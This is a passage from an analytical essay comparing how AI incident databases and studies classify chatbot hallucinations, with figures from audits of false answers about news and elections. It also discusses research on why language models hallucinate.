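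The two counts cover different numbers of incidents, so the gap between them doesn't show that GMF annotators missed about 70 cases. Simon Mylius generated the MIT classifications automatically, and they cover 988 incidents, according to the totals on the same page. GMF covered 188 at the last published count. The GMF label applies to about 19% of the incidents GMF covered, compared with about 11% for the MIT category, though the incidents that GMF annotators chose may not be typical.

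The two schemes also count different things. Subdomain 3.1 includes systems that only spread falsehoods, such as YouTube's recommendation algorithm in incident 348. But each incident seems to get only one MIT subdomain, so if a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, the incident can go under 3.1 or 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", but not both. A GMF annotator can apply the label alongside any number of other tags.

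A fairer comparison would use only the incidents that have both kinds of annotation. The most informative incidents would be those in 3.1 that GMF annotators tagged without using the label. In some of these, the annotator may have preferred to tag a deeper cause, and in others the software may have misclassified the incident.

### A study of 499 generative AI incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They combined the AIID with the AIAAIC repository, another public collection, and kept only incidents in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They didn't use the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader.

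Two of the researchers practised together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest separately and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups harmed and every contributing failure. They therefore recorded harm and failure separately, as in the AIID when an incident has both CSET and GMF annotations. If a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. This could exaggerate the harms but shouldn't affect the failures much.

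One paper's 14 failure categories include "Hallucination", which closely matches the label. It applies when a system presents false, misleading or inaccurate claims as facts, and the paper reports it in 56 incidents, or about 11%. The paper puts gibberish in a different category, for output that doesn't meet users' expectations. That supports keeping the label off incident 642, in which ChatGPT produced nonsense for several hours.

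Malicious use was far more common, with 198 incidents. In 301 incidents, there was a failure in how people used the system. There were failures in development and evaluation (which include hallucination) in 118 incidents, in design in 112 and in release in nine. These numbers overlap because an incident could have several failures. Li and colleagues conclude that most reported incidents stem from use rather than technical faults. So even if GMF covered every technical failure in the database, it would leave out much of the harm that people do with AI-generated falsehoods.

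These figures reflect what people report, and Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overreported. Companies also have little incentive to disclose problems they find in design and testing. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 reports about AI of all kinds and found mostly non-malicious harm. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. The difference may also be partly due to method, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the reports.

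Some harms require both a technical failure and a human one. For incidents in which someone presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, the researchers used both the "Hallucination" and "Improper use" labels, the second because the user had failed to check the output. GMF's failure tags cover only technical failures.

Hallucination was the most common failure behind harm to people and organisations that dealt directly with the system. Malicious or undisclosed use more often harmed those who had no direct contact with it. Jonathan Turley's case doesn't fit this pattern, because a hallucination in response to someone else's question harmed him.

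| | GMF | MIT classification | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest category | Misinformation Generation Hazard | 3.1 False or misleading information | Hallucination |
| Incidents in the category | 36 "known" | 105 | 56 |
| Incidents covered | 188 (September 2024) | 988 | 499 |
| Kinds of AI | All | All | Generative only |
| Who assigned it | Expert annotators | Software | Two researchers |
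| Categories per incident | Any number of failures | Apparently one subdomain | Any number of failures |

### A bad output or a technical cause

The AI Incident Database describes GMF as a taxonomy for analysing the causes of failure, though the passage is misplaced on the French version of its MIT page. The main objection to the label is that it names a bad output rather than a cause, so an engineer would learn from it what to prevent but not how to prevent it.

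Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a standard method in safety engineering, separates failures from their causes. As Li and colleagues describe it, analysts list what each part of a system should do and how it can go wrong, then identify the impact and cause of each failure. Stating falsehoods is one way a chatbot can go wrong, so analysts using this method would record its cause as a separate entry.

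*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part causal account that suggests what that entry might contain. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. The paper relates writing true statements to the simpler task of sorting statements into correct and incorrect ones. If a model can't distinguish a fact from a plausible falsehood, it will make errors in sorting and corresponding errors in what it writes.

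The second part explains why these errors persist. Developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly averages 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and it would raise the average score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the established tests, because they don't expect additional hallucination tests to solve the problem while the dominant ones still reward guessing.

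Unlike the label, this account suggests what to fix. But an annotator could rarely confirm it for a particular incident. It explains why language models hallucinate in general, so it would apply about equally to Turley's case, the invented references and the fake decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this explanation as one of three that complement each other. Another is a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, so developers would be able to manage the problem but not eliminate it. The third is training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. An annotator working from a newspaper article has no good way to tell how much each contributed.

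This difficulty is also the best argument for the label. Outsiders can verify that an output is false, as The Washington Post did in Turley's case, whereas a tag for the model's training incentives would be closer to a guess. GMF also allows several failure tags per incident, so the label can be used alongside a tag for a deeper cause.

The argument depends on annotators adding that second tag. The pilot's average of 3.78 failure causes per incident suggests they often did, but the published counts don't show how many of the label's 36 "known" uses appear with another tag. The objection seems right to me where the label is the only failure tag.

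### What news reports can teach

The shortage of causal detail affects the whole database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AIID. They agree with several earlier researchers that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake.

Investigations can add a lot to what is known about an incident. After an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published detailed reports, and Macrae used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk. Most incidents in the AIID have no such reports. Its editors have tried to make up for this by recording official responses from developers and deployers, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had one.

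Richards and colleagues also write that no incidents have speculative labels from experts. That appears to be wrong. GMF tags are such labels, and Paeth and colleagues had counted 188 incidents with them by September 2024, six months before Richards and colleagues downloaded their data. They may have missed the tags because the download they describe contained only a table of incidents and a table of reports.

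They think the data can still show how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI does harm. They found that having an identifiable company to blame didn't make accountability more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology firm had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for action and new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did. Because the database is a biased sample, these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

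For this kind of research, the label could be more useful for finding incidents than for explaining them. A researcher could collect the incidents that have it and compare what the companies did next, such as correcting the output, blocking a name or waiting for a lawsuit. Annotators could support that work without knowing why a model produced false output, as long as they identified such output consistently and covered more of the database.

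### Why incident counts give no error rate

The AIID can't be used to calculate an error rate, which is the number of false answers divided by the number of all answers, because it contains neither number. Most false answers never reach an editor, and nobody submits the correct ones. A rise in the label's count could mean that models became less accurate, that more people used them, or that more journalists covered their mistakes.

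A single entry can also represent many falsehoods. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), covers an entire audit of leading chatbots.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, carried out that audit in August 2025. It tested ten AI tools with prompts based on its catalogue of provably false claims, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the tools repeated false information 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The tools also stopped declining to answer over that period.

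| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated false information | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Remaining answers | 51% | 65% |
| False share of answers given (approx.) | 26% | 35% |

If the remaining answers were accurate, accurate answers also became more common. Among the answers the tools gave, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, well short of doubling. NewsGuard blames web search, which led chatbots to draw on unreliable sites, including some that Russian disinformation operations had seeded. But the rate for the French company Mistral stayed at 37% in both years, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). By January 2026 the average rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), but that audit covered 11 chatbots, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

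NewsGuard's rates apply to questions about claims that it already knew to be false, and most people's questions are different. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives from Russia, China and Iran for a similar test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

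An October 2026 audit avoided much of this problem by taking its questions from Google's most popular autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races in the US midterm elections. Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI platforms.

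In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The definition of an error matters as much as the choice of questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on voting in ten US states. It found fault with 29% of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions. More than half of the faulty answers were correct but incomplete or unclear. Of all the answers, 6% were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. An annotator applying the label would look mainly at these last two groups, because an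 incomplete answer isn't necessarily false. The researchers chose the states partly because their election rules were changing or in dispute, so the rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.
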